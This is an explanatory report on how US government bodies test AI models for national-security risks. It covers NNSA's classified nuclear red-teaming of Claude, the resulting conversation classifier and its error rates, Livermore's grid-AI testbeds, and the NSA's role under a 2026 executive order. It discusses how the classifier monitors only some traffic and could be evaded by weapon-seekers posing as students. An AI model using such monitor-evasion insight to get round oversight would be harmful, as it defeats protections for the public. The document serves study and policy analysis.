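# National Laboratories and Classified Testing as Lasting Homes for Government AI Expertise

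## The institutions that test AI for the US government

The United States government tests advanced AI models to learn whether they could help someone build a weapon, break into a computer network or do other serious harm. A tester may ask a model technical questions and grade the answers, or give it a task such as finding a flaw in software. In red-teaming, experts try to bring out a model's harmful or unwanted behaviour. Some of this work is open, but in classified testing only people with a security clearance may see the questions, answers or results.

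Security institutions and a civilian institute test AI for the US government. Security institutions are those whose main mission is defence, intelligence or nuclear weapons. The most important ones for AI are the Department of Energy's weapons laboratories, the agency that oversees them, and the National Security Agency (NSA). A civilian institute is a government body that tests or studies AI outside the defence and intelligence agencies. The United States has one, a small centre in the Commerce Department. Officials and researchers disagree about which institutions should house the government's AI expertise in the long run, and much of the disagreement is about how these institutions employ people and who may read their findings.

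### The Department of Energy and its laboratories

The Department of Energy maintains American nuclear weapons. It has 17 national laboratories, the oldest of which date back to the Manhattan Project, the wartime programme that built the first atomic bombs. Ten belong to its Office of Science and do mostly open research in fields like particle physics and supercomputing. Three are weapons laboratories. Los Alamos, in New Mexico, and Lawrence Livermore, in California, design the nuclear explosives. Sandia, with its main site in Albuquerque, engineers the rest of the weapon, including the parts that arm and fire it.

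The weapons laboratories answer to the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), a semi-autonomous agency inside the department. Its main task is stockpile stewardship, which means keeping the nuclear weapons reliable. The United States has not conducted a nuclear test explosion since 1992, so this work depends on experiments and simulation. The laboratories therefore have very large computers and many people who know how a weapon works. NNSA experts have drawn on that knowledge to test Claude, Anthropic's AI model.

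### How a contractor runs a government laboratory

The government owns the weapons laboratories, and private contractors run them. The Department of Energy (2021) calls such a site "government-owned, contractor-operated" and traces the arrangement to the Manhattan Project. The department sets the goals and provides the funding, while the contractor hires the staff and manages the daily work. A physicist at Los Alamos therefore works for a company, Triad National Security, and is not a civil servant. The department keeps an office of federal employees at each site to supervise the contractor.

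Sixteen of the 17 national laboratories are federally funded research and development centers (FFRDCs). The government owns or sponsors an FFRDC, a contractor runs it, and federal rules restrict its outside work. The exception, the National Energy Technology Laboratory, has federal staff. Twelve agencies sponsor a total of 41 FFRDCs, according to the Congressional Research Service report *Federally Funded Research and Development Centers (FFRDCs)* (Gallo, 2026). The model is based on an old belief that the government is too inflexible to recruit and keep scientists, and many federal limits on pay and hiring do not apply to contractors.

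The Department of Energy's *Office of Laboratory Policy* credits contractors with attracting scientists who would probably refuse to work for a government laboratory. The department is praising its own model, and we cannot infer from its count of 62 Nobel laureates what a federal workforce would have achieved. Still, it seems safe to say that a cut to a laboratory's budget directly affects its staff, but a freeze on federal hiring does not.

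A contract initially lasts up to five years, and the department can extend it by up to five years at a time. At least once every five years, the department reviews whether it still needs the laboratory, then either extends the contract or opens it to competition. According to the DOE Office of Science's *Management & Operating (M&O) Contracts*, the criteria include how well the current operator has performed, whether a competition would bring better or cheaper work, and what a change would disrupt. The Secretary of Energy makes the final decision.

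The same operator can run a national laboratory for decades. UChicago Argonne won a competition in 2006 to run Argonne National Laboratory, near Chicago, for five years, and could earn up to 15 more through good performance. That contract could run no later than 30 September 2026. Bennet (2026) reported in *Energy Department Signs Contract to Extend Management of Argonne National Laboratory* that the same operator keeps the laboratory under a new five-year contract from 1 October. The nonprofit Battelle has run Pacific Northwest National Laboratory, in Washington State, since the mid-1960s and has never had to compete for it again.

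The weapons laboratories have changed hands more often. According to the National Center for Science and Engineering Statistics' *Master Government List of Federally Funded R&D Centers* (2026), the University of California ran Los Alamos until 2006 and Livermore until 2007. Los Alamos changed operators again in 2018. At Sandia, a Honeywell subsidiary replaced a Lockheed Martin subsidiary in 2017. In such handovers, most of the workforce stays under a new employer, and the buildings and classified information stay too. The department sees its ability to replace a bad operator without breaking up the laboratory as one of the model's main attractions.

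Because an FFRDC's staff may see government secrets and company data that an ordinary contractor would never see, it may not use that access to compete with private firms for federal research contracts. It may work for other agencies when no private firm has the capability, so a laboratory could test AI for another agency. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) sees another advantage in the restriction. It argues that defence FFRDCs such as MIT's Lincoln Laboratory have no stake in the results of a model's tests because they do not depend on money from AI developers.

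The contractor model has also had problems. Since the early 1990s the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, has listed the department's contract management as a high risk for fraud, waste and mismanagement. Since 2009 the listing has applied to major contracts and projects in two parts of the department, one of them the NNSA. In 2004 the mishandling of classified data and a laser accident closed Los Alamos for seven months, at a cost of $370 million. Other critics, whom Gallo also cites, complain instead that the department now supervises its laboratories so closely that it has lost much of the flexibility the contractor model was meant to provide.

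### The Commerce centre and the National Security Agency

The Commerce centre is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a civilian agency that develops measurement methods and voluntary standards. The Biden administration announced it in November 2023 as the U.S. AI Safety Institute. In June 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick re-established it as the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), and NIST (2025) told its staff and partners that the centre would stay inside NIST. In autumn 2026 it became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). The background to that change is an executive order of 29 September, which the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) presents as replacing the term "Artificial Intelligence" across the government.

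According to NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, the centre is the companies' main contact in the government. It signs voluntary testing agreements with them and leads unclassified evaluations of risks such as cyberattacks and biological or chemical weapons. It also coordinates evaluations with the Defense and Energy departments and the intelligence agencies. No contractor separates the centre from the political appointees who run its department. By November 2026 its staff were reporting informally to a White House office, according to PBS News' *AP sources* (2026).

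The NSA belongs to the Defense Department, also called the Department of War since September 2025. It intercepts foreign communications and protects the government's most sensitive networks, so its staff know how to both attack and defend computer systems. Its role in AI testing grew with Executive Order 14409 of 2 June 2026, which calls for a classified benchmark of models' cyber skills. By August the agency wanted access to "all" AI models, according to *NSA wants access to 'all' AI models, top official says* (DiMolfetta, 2026), though its deputy director did not say which companies had joined the voluntary programme.

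### TRAINS and the borrowing of experts

No single one of these bodies employs every specialist that the tests require. A chemist who can judge a recipe for nerve agent and an engineer who can judge a piece of malicious code usually work for different agencies. In November 2024 the Commerce centre therefore convened the Testing Risks of AI for National Security Taskforce, or TRAINS, and took the chair. The other founding members were

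- the Defense Department, including the NSA and the department's chief AI office
- the Department of Homeland Security, including its cybersecurity agency, CISA
- the National Institutes of Health
- the Department of Energy, with ten of its national laboratories.

The Department of Energy's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Establishes New U.S. Government Taskforce* (2024) names ten laboratories, including all three weapons laboratories. The others are Argonne, Brookhaven, Idaho, Lawrence Berkeley, Oak Ridge, Pacific Northwest and Savannah River. By May 2026 the taskforce had participants from more than ten agencies, according to an update to NIST's original announcement of the same title.

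A hub like this borrows experts, whereas a larger body would hire them. Pacific Northwest, for example, chose Jessica Baweja, a research psychologist, and Nathan Hodas, who leads its investment in generative AI, to represent it on the taskforce (PNNL, 2024), and both still work for the laboratory. The members share their knowledge and equipment, write tests and red-team together, and the Commerce centre contributes its agreements with AI companies. According to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, developers often give the centre models with their safeguards reduced or removed, and evaluators from across the government may take part in the tests.

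Borrowing staff is cheap and quick, and it lets a small office use people it could never recruit. But each side can lose what the other provides. The laboratory may lose access to the models its chemist was testing if the hub closes, and the hub will have nobody to judge the models' answers if the laboratory recalls the chemist.

### Clearances, Restricted Data and classified networks

A security clearance is the government's formal judgement, after a background investigation, that a person may see classified information. Most agencies use the levels Confidential, Secret and Top Secret. The Department of Energy also has L and Q clearances, and the most sensitive nuclear weapons information requires a Q. Even with a clearance, people may see only the information they need for their jobs. Investigations can take months, and with few exceptions applicants must be US citizens, which excludes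 many AI researchers.

Ordinary information becomes classified when an authorised official decides that its release would harm national security. Under the Atomic Energy Act of 1954, however, nuclear information known as Restricted Data is classified from its creation, whoever produces it, which lawyers call being "born secret". Restricted Data covers the design, manufacture and use of nuclear weapons, the production of special nuclear material (chiefly plutonium and enriched uranium) and the use of that material to produce energy, except for whatever the government has since declassified. In theory, a student working alone could create Restricted Data, and on a plain reading of the law, an AI model could too.

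If an AI company's model gives a detailed answer about bomb design, staff without clearances cannot lawfully look up the correct answer, so they cannot tell whether the model has revealed something dangerous or made something up. A weapons designer could tell at once but is not allowed to explain any mistake to them.

Classified networks are computer systems with no connection to the public internet, and only people with clearances may use them, usually in guarded rooms. This makes AI testing awkward because the most advanced models normally run in the companies' own data centres. Testers can either send questions out to the company's model, making sure the questions reveal nothing secret, or the company can allow a copy of the model onto the classified network. When NIST announced the Commerce centre's May 2026 agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, it noted that they allow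 for testing in classified environments.

### The four parts of expertise

It makes sense to divide expertise in AI testing into four parts: people, tools and test material, access to models, and legal authority. An agency may have some of these and lack others.

People matter because some of what a weapons designer or an experienced hacker knows is tacit knowledge, which people learn by doing and cannot fully write down. Tools and test material include question sets with answer keys, the software that runs the tests, and secure computers. Access to models means testers can examine a model early and closely enough to find its dangers, ideally before release and with its safeguards off. Legal authority is the statute or order that gives an institution its task, and any power to demand a model or decide what happens as a result of a test.

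In the spring of 2026 the Commerce centre kept its access to AI models but lost the lead on one of the main risks it had been testing for. On 5 May it announced the three new agreements, and by then it had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on unreleased models. Four weeks later President Trump signed Executive Order 14409. *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, as the order is titled, gives the director of the NSA the decision on which models have cyber skills advanced enough to count as "covered frontier models". The Commerce Department has a consulting role in designing the process, but the order does not list it among those the director consults on the decision itself. The NSA did not gain any power to compel access, since the order rules out mandatory licensing and companies share their models by choice.

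Authority that comes from an executive order is also easy to withdraw. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) recounts that Trump rescinded President Biden's main order on AI on 20 January 2025, the day he returned to office. The durability of a body's expertise is how far its people, tools, access and authority survive a change of political leadership like that one. But a body could keep all four and still be of little use to anyone outside it. Tech Policy Press' *Transparency and Accountability Gaps in Trump's New AI Executive Order* raises this concern about the NSA's new role, questioning who will be able to learn the conclusions of its evaluations. The questions are therefore which kind of institution keeps all four from one administration to the next, and who can use what it knows.

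## How AI models are tested for nuclear weapons knowledge

To test whether its model could help someone make a dangerous virus, a company can hire virologists to grade the model's advice and then publish most of the results. This does not work for nuclear weapons, because much of the information needed to grade the answers is Restricted Data. Even physicists with the right clearance are not allowed to bring it into a company's ordinary offices or put it on its ordinary computers.

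### What the Atomic Energy Act forbids

The Atomic Energy Act covers much more than leaks from government files. Zhang and Henderson explain in *AI “Born Secret”?* that anyone who communicates, receives or tampers with Restricted Data can face fines and prison if they intend to injure the United States or have reason to believe that someone will use the data to injure it. The Attorney General can also ask a court to stop someone about to break the law.

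The best-known use of that power came in 1979, after the writer Howard Morland pieced together how a hydrogen bomb works from interviews with scientists and Energy Department employees and wrote an article about it for *The Progressive*. The information he collected was already public, but the government argued that the article was dangerous because it combined concepts that nobody had disclosed together before. A judge, with some apprehension, temporarily barred publication. The government dropped the case later that year after similar material appeared elsewhere, so no higher court decided whether the ban was lawful.

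Like Morland, a chatbot can combine scattered public statements into one explanation. Zhang and Henderson therefore think there is a high chance that the Act applies to a model that gives instructions for a nuclear bomb, even if it drew only on public sources. They add that a developer that has publicly warned of nuclear risks from AI would find it hard to argue that it had no reason to expect harm. Their prediction rests on one preliminary ruling about a magazine, and another court might well rule differently. But a company's lawyers have to take the possibility seriously, and it is a good reason for the company not to search its own model for bomb designs without the government.

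Testing makes the legal problem worse, because a tester tries to get the most dangerous answer the model can give. If the test succeeds on an ordinary company computer, that computer may then contain Restricted Data. The grades can also reveal secrets. If a model gives two rival explanations that both circulate online, and a weapons designer marks one of them correct, anyone who sees the mark knows which to believe. The government therefore has reason to keep both the questions and the detailed results to itself.

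Letting anyone download a model's weights, the very long list of numbers that stores what it has learned, raises a harder question. Zhang and Henderson suggest that if people can retrieve nuclear secrets from published weights, the weights themselves may be "born secret". A company that keeps its weights private can at least filter the model's answers, but nobody can recall weights once others have copied them, so a test after release comes too late. Zhang and Henderson want the government to set clear thresholds and a clear procedure for testing, because backchannel conversations may work for a handful of large companies but not for the smaller ones that will reach the same thresholds later.

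The Act may also prevent states from regulating nuclear information. It has no clause that preserves state law, so the federal government may already have exclusive authority. Zhang and Henderson give the example of SB-1047, a failed 2024 California bill that would have made developers liable if their models led to mass casualties from nuclear and other weapons. If they are right, a state could set up its own AI regulator and still have no authority over the nuclear risks of AI.

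### What developers disclose in their system cards

Developers describe their safety tests in a system card, a document they publish alongside a new model. When OpenAI released its o1 model in 2024, it ran nuclear and radiological tests using unclassified information. It concluded that the model, with its safeguards in place, could not meaningfully help anyone develop a nuclear or radiological weapon. However, it warned that it could not properly assess certain steps without classified information or Restricted Data, and that a comprehensive evaluation would require the Department of Energy. The conclusion about o1 is weak evidence about the much stronger models of 2026, but the warning still applies because the limit comes from the law and does not depend on how good the model is.

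Anthropic runs no nuclear or radiological evaluations itself and relies on NNSA to do them under a formal partnership that began in February 2024. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6, released in February, covers the subject in a single paragraph. The company does not publish the results, and NNSA gives it only "high-level metrics and guidance", so Anthropic presumably doesn't know exactly which questions its model got right. The same card has pages of results on biology, including a trial in which people with access to the model did about twice as well as people without it.

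Secrecy can also limit a company's judgement outside the nuclear field. Anthropic concluded in its *System Card* (2025) for Claude Opus 4.5 that the model could not raise a second-tier state bioweapons programme to the level of a first-tier one, but it was less sure of this than it wanted to be. It attributed this doubt partly to "information access restrictions", which limited its understanding of who might attempt such a thing and what they could already do.

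By September 2026 the separate nuclear section was gone. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 has sections on chemical and biological weapons, autonomy and cyberattacks, but none on nuclear weapons. The compliance framework Anthropic publishes under a California law still includes radiological and nuclear threats, so the company has not formally dropped the subject. In the months between the two cards, the government moved to block Anthropic's products, a dispute that Loyola University Chicago's *The Government’s Block of Anthropic and the Future of AI Procurement* discusses. We cannot tell from the dates alone whether NNSA stopped testing the company's models.

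### From red-teaming to a classifier

Most of what outsiders know about this kind of testing comes from NNSA's work with Anthropic. In April 2024, NNSA experts began red-teaming Claude 3 Sonnet, which Anthropic had released that spring. Axios' *Anthropic, feds test whether AI will share sensitive nuke info* made the work public in November, reporting that the experts wanted to know whether people could misuse the model for purposes such as developing nuclear weapons. The pilot programme ran until February 2025, which gave the experts time to test the newer Claude 3.5 Sonnet too.

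The tests took place in a Top Secret environment, where the experts could ask questions they could never type into a public chatbot and the answers stayed inside the secure system. Anthropic used its existing partnership with Amazon Web Services to prepare Claude for government use, and it believes nobody had used a frontier model (one of the most advanced) in such an environment before. Wendin Smith, the NNSA official in charge of counterterrorism and counterproliferation, told Axios that the agency's expertise made it "uniquely situated" to support this type of evaluation. Anthropic did not disclose what the experts found.

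The programme continued after the change of administration in January 2025. After about a year of red-teaming, NNSA and Anthropic moved from measuring the risk to reducing it. NNSA drew up a list of indicators that separate worrying conversations about weapons development from harmless ones about nuclear energy, medicine or policy. It wrote the list at a classification level that let it share the indicators with Anthropic, whose staff used them to build a classifier. Anthropic's announcement compares the classifier to an email spam filter.

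The list lets Anthropic screen conversations without access to classified information. Red-teaming measures what the model knows, and only someone with that access can grade the answers. The classifier sorts conversations by what the user seems to want, so an attempt to design a weapon should trigger it whether the model's answers are right or wrong.

To test the classifier, NNSA could not share classified material, and Anthropic did not want to share its users' conversations. Anthropic therefore used example prompts from NNSA to generate more than 300 synthetic ones, according to FedScoop's *Anthropic developing a new tool to detect concerning AI talk*. It ran these through the classifier and sent the results to NNSA, which checked them against the correct labels. Anthropic then refined the classifier and repeated the process. In August 2025, sixteen months after the first red-teaming, Anthropic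 announced that the classifier was running on part of Claude's live traffic.

NNSA's own equipment seems to have slowed its testing of AI models. According to the Technology Modernization Fund's *Modernizing National Emergency Response and Artificial Intelligence Security Infrastructure*, limited infrastructure was preventing the agency from evaluating models quickly for nuclear security threats. The fund, which pays for federal agencies' computer upgrades, began giving NNSA money at the end of 2025. The $28.4 million investment also has to pay for wildfire tracking and software used in radiological emergencies. In June 2026, NNSA launched a cloud system with Amazon for data at the level of Secret and Restricted Data (NNSA, 2026). Such a system could in principle hold both a model and the answer key, although NNSA presented it as a milestone in its general digital modernisation.

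### What 96% accuracy means

Anthropic reported that in preliminary testing, the classifier caught 94.8% of the nuclear weapons queries (its true positive rate) and labelled the other 5.2% as harmless. It flagged none of the harmless prompts, so its false positive rate was zero. Overall, 96.2% of its labels were correct, which headlines rounded to 96%. Axios first reported in *Anthropic, DOE team up to spot dangerous nuclear chats* that the classifier had labelled 5.2% of harmless conversations as harmful, and later corrected the story.

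The announcement does not give the number of harmless prompts in the test, but we can estimate it from the error rates. The classifier missed 5.2% of weapons queries and made no other errors, so its overall error rate of 3.8% implies that about 73% of the prompts (0.038 ÷ 0.052) were weapons queries. If the test used 300 prompts, roughly 220 were weapons queries, of which the classifier missed 11 or 12, and only about 80 were harmless.

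In real use, harmless conversations vastly outnumber concerning ones, so even an accurate classifier can flag far more harmless conversations than concerning ones. As a hypothetical example, suppose that 10 out of 1,000,000 conversations are concerning, and that a classifier flags 96% of concerning conversations (its sensitivity) and clears 96% of harmless ones (its specificity). On average, it catches 9.6 of the 10 concerning conversations, but it also flags 4% of the 999,990 harmless ones, or about 40,000. A staff member who opens a flagged conversation has about a 1 in 4,200 chance of finding a concerning one.

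If the false positive rate were 0.01% instead of 4%, the classifier would still catch about 10 concerning conversations but would flag only about 100 harmless ones, so roughly 1 flag in 11 would be right. A small team could read all the flagged conversations in a day or two. Overall accuracy does little to distinguish a good classifier from a bad one here, because a classifier that never flagged anything would be 99.999% accurate.

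Anthropic's test produced no false positives, but about 80 harmless prompts are far too few to show that the true rate is below 0.01%. The statistical "rule of three" says that if *n* independent trials produce no errors, the true error rate could still be as high as about 3/*n*, at 95% confidence. If the true error rate is *p*, the chance of getting through *n* trials without an error is (1 − *p*)^*n*. This falls to 5% when *p* is about 3/*n*, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3.

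| Harmless prompts tested, with no errors | Highest plausible false positive rate | False alarms per million harmless conversations at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 80 | about 3.7% | about 37,000 |
| 300 | 1% | 10,000 |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 100 |

The test used 80 harmless prompts, so it cannot rule out a false positive rate nearly as high as the 4% in the example. The true rate on live traffic is probably much lower, because most conversations have nothing to do with nuclear physics and the classifier is unlikely to flag them. But the published test does not prove this, and even the rule of three assumes that the test prompts resemble what people really write.

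Anthropic found real traffic "more complex and surprising" than its synthetic data. When events in the Middle East put nuclear weapons in the news, the classifier wrongly flagged some conversations that were only about the news. Anthropic caught these mistakes with a second tool, which has more context because it summarises several flagged conversations together. A second stage like this can help a great deal with rare events. If it cleared 99% of the 40,000 false alarms in the example, 400 would remain.

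There is less evidence that the classifier catches real misuse. Anthropic's red-teamers, who did not know it was running, sent Claude deliberately concerning prompts during routine tests, and the classifier flagged them. This is encouraging, but someone who wanted a weapon would try to sound like a student or a reactor engineer. The 94.8% figure may also be slightly too high, since Anthropic refined the classifier through repeated rounds of similar testing, and its announcement does not make clear whether the final figures came from new prompts.

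Anthropic has published no error rates for live traffic. It described the classifier as an experimental addition that monitors "a percentage" of conversations, but did not say what percentage. The percentage matters as much as the sensitivity, because if the classifier monitored a tenth of the traffic in the example, it would on average check only one of the 10 concerning conversations.

NNSA confirmed the labels in the synthetic test, but in live use Anthropic's staff decide whether a flag was right, without confirmed labels to check against. They can easily recognise a chat about the news, but judging a detailed technical conversation might require a weapons designer, and the announcement does not explain how such cases are handled.

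### What outsiders can check

Anyone can redo the arithmetic above and compare one system card with the next. NNSA officials have also spoken publicly about the red-teaming, so there is no reason to doubt that it took place. Nearly everything else must be taken on trust, because the public does not know what NNSA asked the models, how well they answered, what is on the list of indicators, or whether the classifier has ever detected a real attempt to build a weapon.

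The red-teaming results are secret, and we cannot infer from the classifier's existence that they were alarming. NNSA and Anthropic might have built the classifier because Claude's answers revealed too much about nuclear weapons, or as an easy precaution against later models.

The results deserve some trust because NNSA does not sell chatbots and its experts know the subject better than anyone at an AI company. But NNSA helped build the classifier that it validated, and Anthropic benefits from a reputation for safety. No independent party has published a check of the results.

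The industry may not fill the gap. Anthropic promised to share its approach with the Frontier Model Forum, an association of leading AI companies, and a spokesperson told FedScoop that other developers could easily implement the tool. The forum now has a group working on nuclear risks. But the forum considers publications on this subject potentially dangerous in themselves and, according to its *AI-Nuclear Workstream*, will release material only after careful expert review. That is sensible, but outsiders will probably learn little from the forum about how well any company's safeguards work.

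### Whether chatbots add to the nuclear danger

Testing chatbots for nuclear weapons knowledge is worthwhile only if a chatbot could make a nuclear attack more likely, and there are good reasons to doubt that. The basic physics is old and much of it is public. In 1976 John Aristotle Phillips, an undergraduate at Princeton, designed a nuclear weapon on paper using only public information, and the government classified the result. He wanted to show that almost any intelligent person could do the same, and that the country therefore needed stronger safeguards on plutonium. A chatbot that produced a similar design today would not obviously change much.

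Someone with a nuclear weapon design still needs plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are very hard to make and which governments guard, as well as the skills and equipment to turn them into a weapon. International safeguards concentrate on this bottleneck. *Fission for Algorithms* (2025), from the AI Now Institute, defines their purpose as deterring the spread of nuclear weapons by detecting the misuse of nuclear material or technology early. If this bottleneck is the main obstacle, a chatbot filter that blocks design information protects the part of the problem that needs it least. The institute, a critic of the AI industry, is worried about a different nuclear danger from AI: that governments will weaken safety rules to build reactors faster, and will use generative AI to speed up licensing.

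Zhang and Henderson have some sympathy with this. They suggest that if ordinary people can use AI to reconstruct nuclear secrets, perhaps governments should worry less about restricting information and more about what happens once people have it. One could also doubt what the tests prove. A model that has never seen classified information may do badly on NNSA's questions because it does not know the answers, and we would learn little from that about a later model that could work them out.

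The last objection is a reason to test every new model, and Anthropic describes its work with NNSA as ongoing. It is also less safe than it was in 2024 to assume that a model can only repeat what it has read. Anthropic credits Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 with improved abilities in "novel mathematical and scientific reasoning". Such a system might produce a more advanced design than a student's rough one from 1976.

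The argument about materials is strong for a lone individual, who has no plutonium and no realistic way to get any. It is weaker for a government that already has nuclear material and trained staff, and that might use a model to save time or avoid mistakes. Anthropic had such users in mind when it set a higher danger threshold for models that could substantially help "moderately-resourced state programs". The Frontier Model Forum also lists attacks on facilities that process nuclear or radiological materials as a nuclear threat, and the attacker would not need to build a weapon for these.

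Herzog, Berke and colleagues (2026) point out in *AI Is Changing Biological and Nuclear Risks; Governance Must Change Accordingly* that AI companies may be the first to notice a new capability, but that it takes experts on weapons and conflict to judge when it becomes a real danger. Their article, which followed a meeting of more than 100 experts in California in April 2026, calls for a standing forum where the two groups can decide together which capabilities need closer scrutiny. The divide between fields also came up at a Washington meeting in February 2026 on what AI policy can learn from the nuclear age and how AI tools might reduce nuclear risks. Several speakers there complained that the communities involved do not yet share a language or the same assumptions, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Risks* (2026).

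On the public evidence, the sceptics are probably right about the lone bomb-maker, since no chatbot can supply the things that are hardest to get. Their case is weaker for states and for attacks on facilities, where the missing piece might be advice. NNSA is in the best position to test how much a current model would help there. The testing also seems to cost little compared with the harm it might prevent, so it makes sense even if the risk is small.

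## Other AI testing in the laboratories and at the National Security Agency

Government experts also test AI for dangers other than nuclear weapons. Two of the weapons laboratories study what AI could do to power grids and in biology, and since June 2026 the NSA has had the main role in judging how well models can hack. Outsiders can use some of the laboratories' tools, but nearly everything about the NSA's testing is secret.

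### Testing AI and using AI

The national laboratories do much more with AI than test it for dangers. They try out new chips, train models on scientific data and, under the department's Genesis Mission, use AI to speed up research. People who do this work learn a lot about AI, but seeing a model help design a better battery teaches them little about whether it could help someone attack a power station.

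The Department of Energy's *Artificial Intelligence Testbeds at DOE* lists dedicated AI testbeds at seven laboratories, and most of the work it describes is research on hardware, including processors that imitate neurons. But some teams use the same machines to red-team AI models, and they work with other agencies on risks such as cyberattacks and weapons of mass destruction. The department has testbeds and computers for every category of information, from open science to classified data, so a laboratory can test a model alongside classified material that a small civilian office would have nowhere to store. The department does not name the models its teams have red-teamed or give any results.

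### Power systems at Livermore

In April 2026 Lawrence Livermore and the department's energy cybersecurity office launched the Mjölnir AI Testbed, which tests AI models that help plan and run the electricity system. Suppose a utility uses a model to forecast how much power a city will need the next day. An attacker who slightly altered the model's weather data might throw the forecast off enough to leave the utility short of power. Sending the model thousands of queries might also reveal private information about customers.

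Mjölnir users upload a model and run adversarial tests, which are deliberate attempts to manipulate it or make it leak data. According to the Department of Energy's *CESER and Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory Launch AI Testbed* (2026), the results indicate how likely the model is to behave unsafely or expose sensitive data, and how it performs when something fails. A utility choosing between two products can see how much more robust one is than the other.

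Mjölnir treats the AI model as a possible target of attack. Livermore's second testbed, Stormbreaker, which followed in July, also treats the model as a possible attacker. It tests large language models (the kind behind chatbots) and AI agents, which carry out tasks with some independence. The tests involve power systems and operational technology, the computers that control physical equipment such as pumps and circuit breakers. Operators can use Stormbreaker to find out how much an AI system would help someone defend a grid and how much it would help someone bring one down.

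An ordinary benchmark compares models fairly by giving them the same fixed set of tasks, but it varies only the model. The Department of Energy's *CESER Releases New Testbed to Advance LLM and Agentic AI Evaluation* (2026) lists five other factors that affect the result: the system's instructions, the user's prompts, any guidance on particular skills, the available tools and the target environment. With three models and three options for each of these factors, there would be 3^6, or 729, possible combinations, of which an ordinary benchmark would test three. A model that fails to break into a simulated substation with one set of tools might succeed with another, so a low score on a fixed benchmark can be falsely reassuring.

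Stormbreaker has two main methods for dealing with this. In "configuration transfer", the tester changes one or more components, keeps the rest the same and measures the effect. In "limit discovery", the tester makes a scenario harder and harder until the model fails. Suppose a model can get into a network with no defences and into one with a password, but fails once someone is monitoring the traffic. The tester now knows roughly where the model's ability ends and can give the next model the same series of scenarios. The limit applies only to the configurations that the tester tried, though, and a better prompt might raise it.

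The department has explained these methods publicly, but its two announcements do not report how any model performed. That is understandable, since a utility would not want others to know how to fool its software. The testbeds show that a weapons laboratory can build AI tests for people without clearances. Mjölnir needs no special agreement with an AI company because users bring their own models. However, testing a utility's forecasting model is no substitute for testing an unreleased frontier model, and neither announcement mentions access to one.

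### Biology at Los Alamos

In July 2024, Los Alamos National Laboratory (2024) announced a study with OpenAI of how advanced AI might add to biological threats. They planned to watch people use a model in a real laboratory. OpenAI intended to include both experts and novices, and to evaluate GPT-4o and a voice system it had not yet released.

Testing people and models together makes sense because much of laboratory biology is tacit knowledge, such as how to tell that a culture has gone wrong. A model might answer every written question correctly and still teach poorly, or do badly on the questions but be very useful to a beginner who can describe a problem and ask what to do next.

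A year later the laboratory reported that AI had guided nonexperts in genetically engineering *E. coli* bacteria to produce insulin, which they then purified. Some of the same skills could help someone make something harmful. Los Alamos National Laboratory's *The science behind human-AI interactions in biological research* (2025) concludes that AI can "uplift" novices' skills for both good and potentially malicious purposes. Uplift is how much better people do with AI than without it.

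The laboratory's summary has no figures, so we do not know how many people took part or how many succeeded. It also does not mention a comparison group that worked without AI. Without one, we cannot tell how much of the novices' success was due to the model, since they might have done almost as well with a search engine.

A later trial outside the government did have a comparison group, and its result was less clear. Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* describes 153 people with very little laboratory experience who had eight weeks to complete a series of tasks. Half could use only the internet, and half could also use the leading AI models of mid-2025. The AI models gave no statistically significant advantage on the hardest measure, which was completing all the core tasks needed to synthesise a virus from scratch.

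The group with AI nevertheless did better on 16 of 17 narrower comparisons. If AI made no difference and the comparisons were independent, the chance of doing better on at least 16 would be 18/2^17, or about 1 in 7,300. But the same people attempted several tasks, so a few talented participants could have raised several scores at once, and the true chance is higher. The trial suggests a modest benefit that was too small to detect clearly on the hardest measure. Los Alamos is probably right that AI can help novices, but its summary can't be used to estimate how much. Both studies also used models much weaker than those of late 2026.

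Los Alamos paid for its study from Laboratory Directed Research and Development, a budget that laboratories spend on research of their own choosing. The study did not need an order from the White House, so a new president could not end the work just by rescinding one. But nobody has to continue it, and it depended on OpenAI to provide the models.

### What Executive Order 14409 sets up

The NSA's testing role comes from Section 3 of Executive Order 14409, which gave three lead agencies 60 days to set up a system for testing the cyber skills of advanced models. They are the Treasury, the Defense Department (through the director of the NSA) and the Department of Homeland Security (through the director of its cybersecurity agency, CISA).

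The lead agencies have to consult the White House chief of staff (through the National Cyber Director), the president's science and technology adviser, and the Commerce Department (through the director of NIST). Section 3 does not name the Department of Energy, whose laboratories could take part only under a general phrase about coordinating with other agencies "as appropriate".

The agencies' first task was to develop the classified benchmark and the threshold that the NSA director uses to designate "covered frontier models". Their second task was to design a voluntary framework under which a developer can

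1. ask the government whether a model under development is covered
2. give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to "other trusted partners"
3. work with the government to choose those partners, who get the model early so that they can strengthen the security of critical infrastructure.

The 30 days come before the release to partners, which may come well before the public release. An earlier draft allowed 90 days. Trump rejected it hours before a planned signing ceremony, according to Breaking Defense's *Trump executive order on AI gives central role to NSA*, and said he did not want to get in the way of America's lead over China. David Sacks, who advises him on AI, welcomed the shorter period because companies could take part without delaying their releases. The Congressional Research Service warns that a review might be too short to identify the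 risks.

The order does not specify what should happen if the testers find something alarming, and it contains no power to delay a release. It states only that section 3 does not authorise mandatory licensing, so the government can still use its powers under other laws. Within weeks of the order, the Commerce Department used export controls to restrict foreign access to one frontier model, according to Horizon's *Who's doing what on AI security in the US government?*

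Companies cannot refuse the label, although they can decline to share their models. Christopher Koopman, who heads the Abundance Institute, complained that the NSA applies the label using a benchmark that companies can neither see nor contest. The order lets the agencies share their assessments with developers "as appropriate", so a company may not learn how its model did. Still, the label carries no legal penalty of its own. It can even help a model spread, because under section 2 CISA must make it easier for hospitals, banks and utilities to get cybersecurity tools, including covered models where appropriate.

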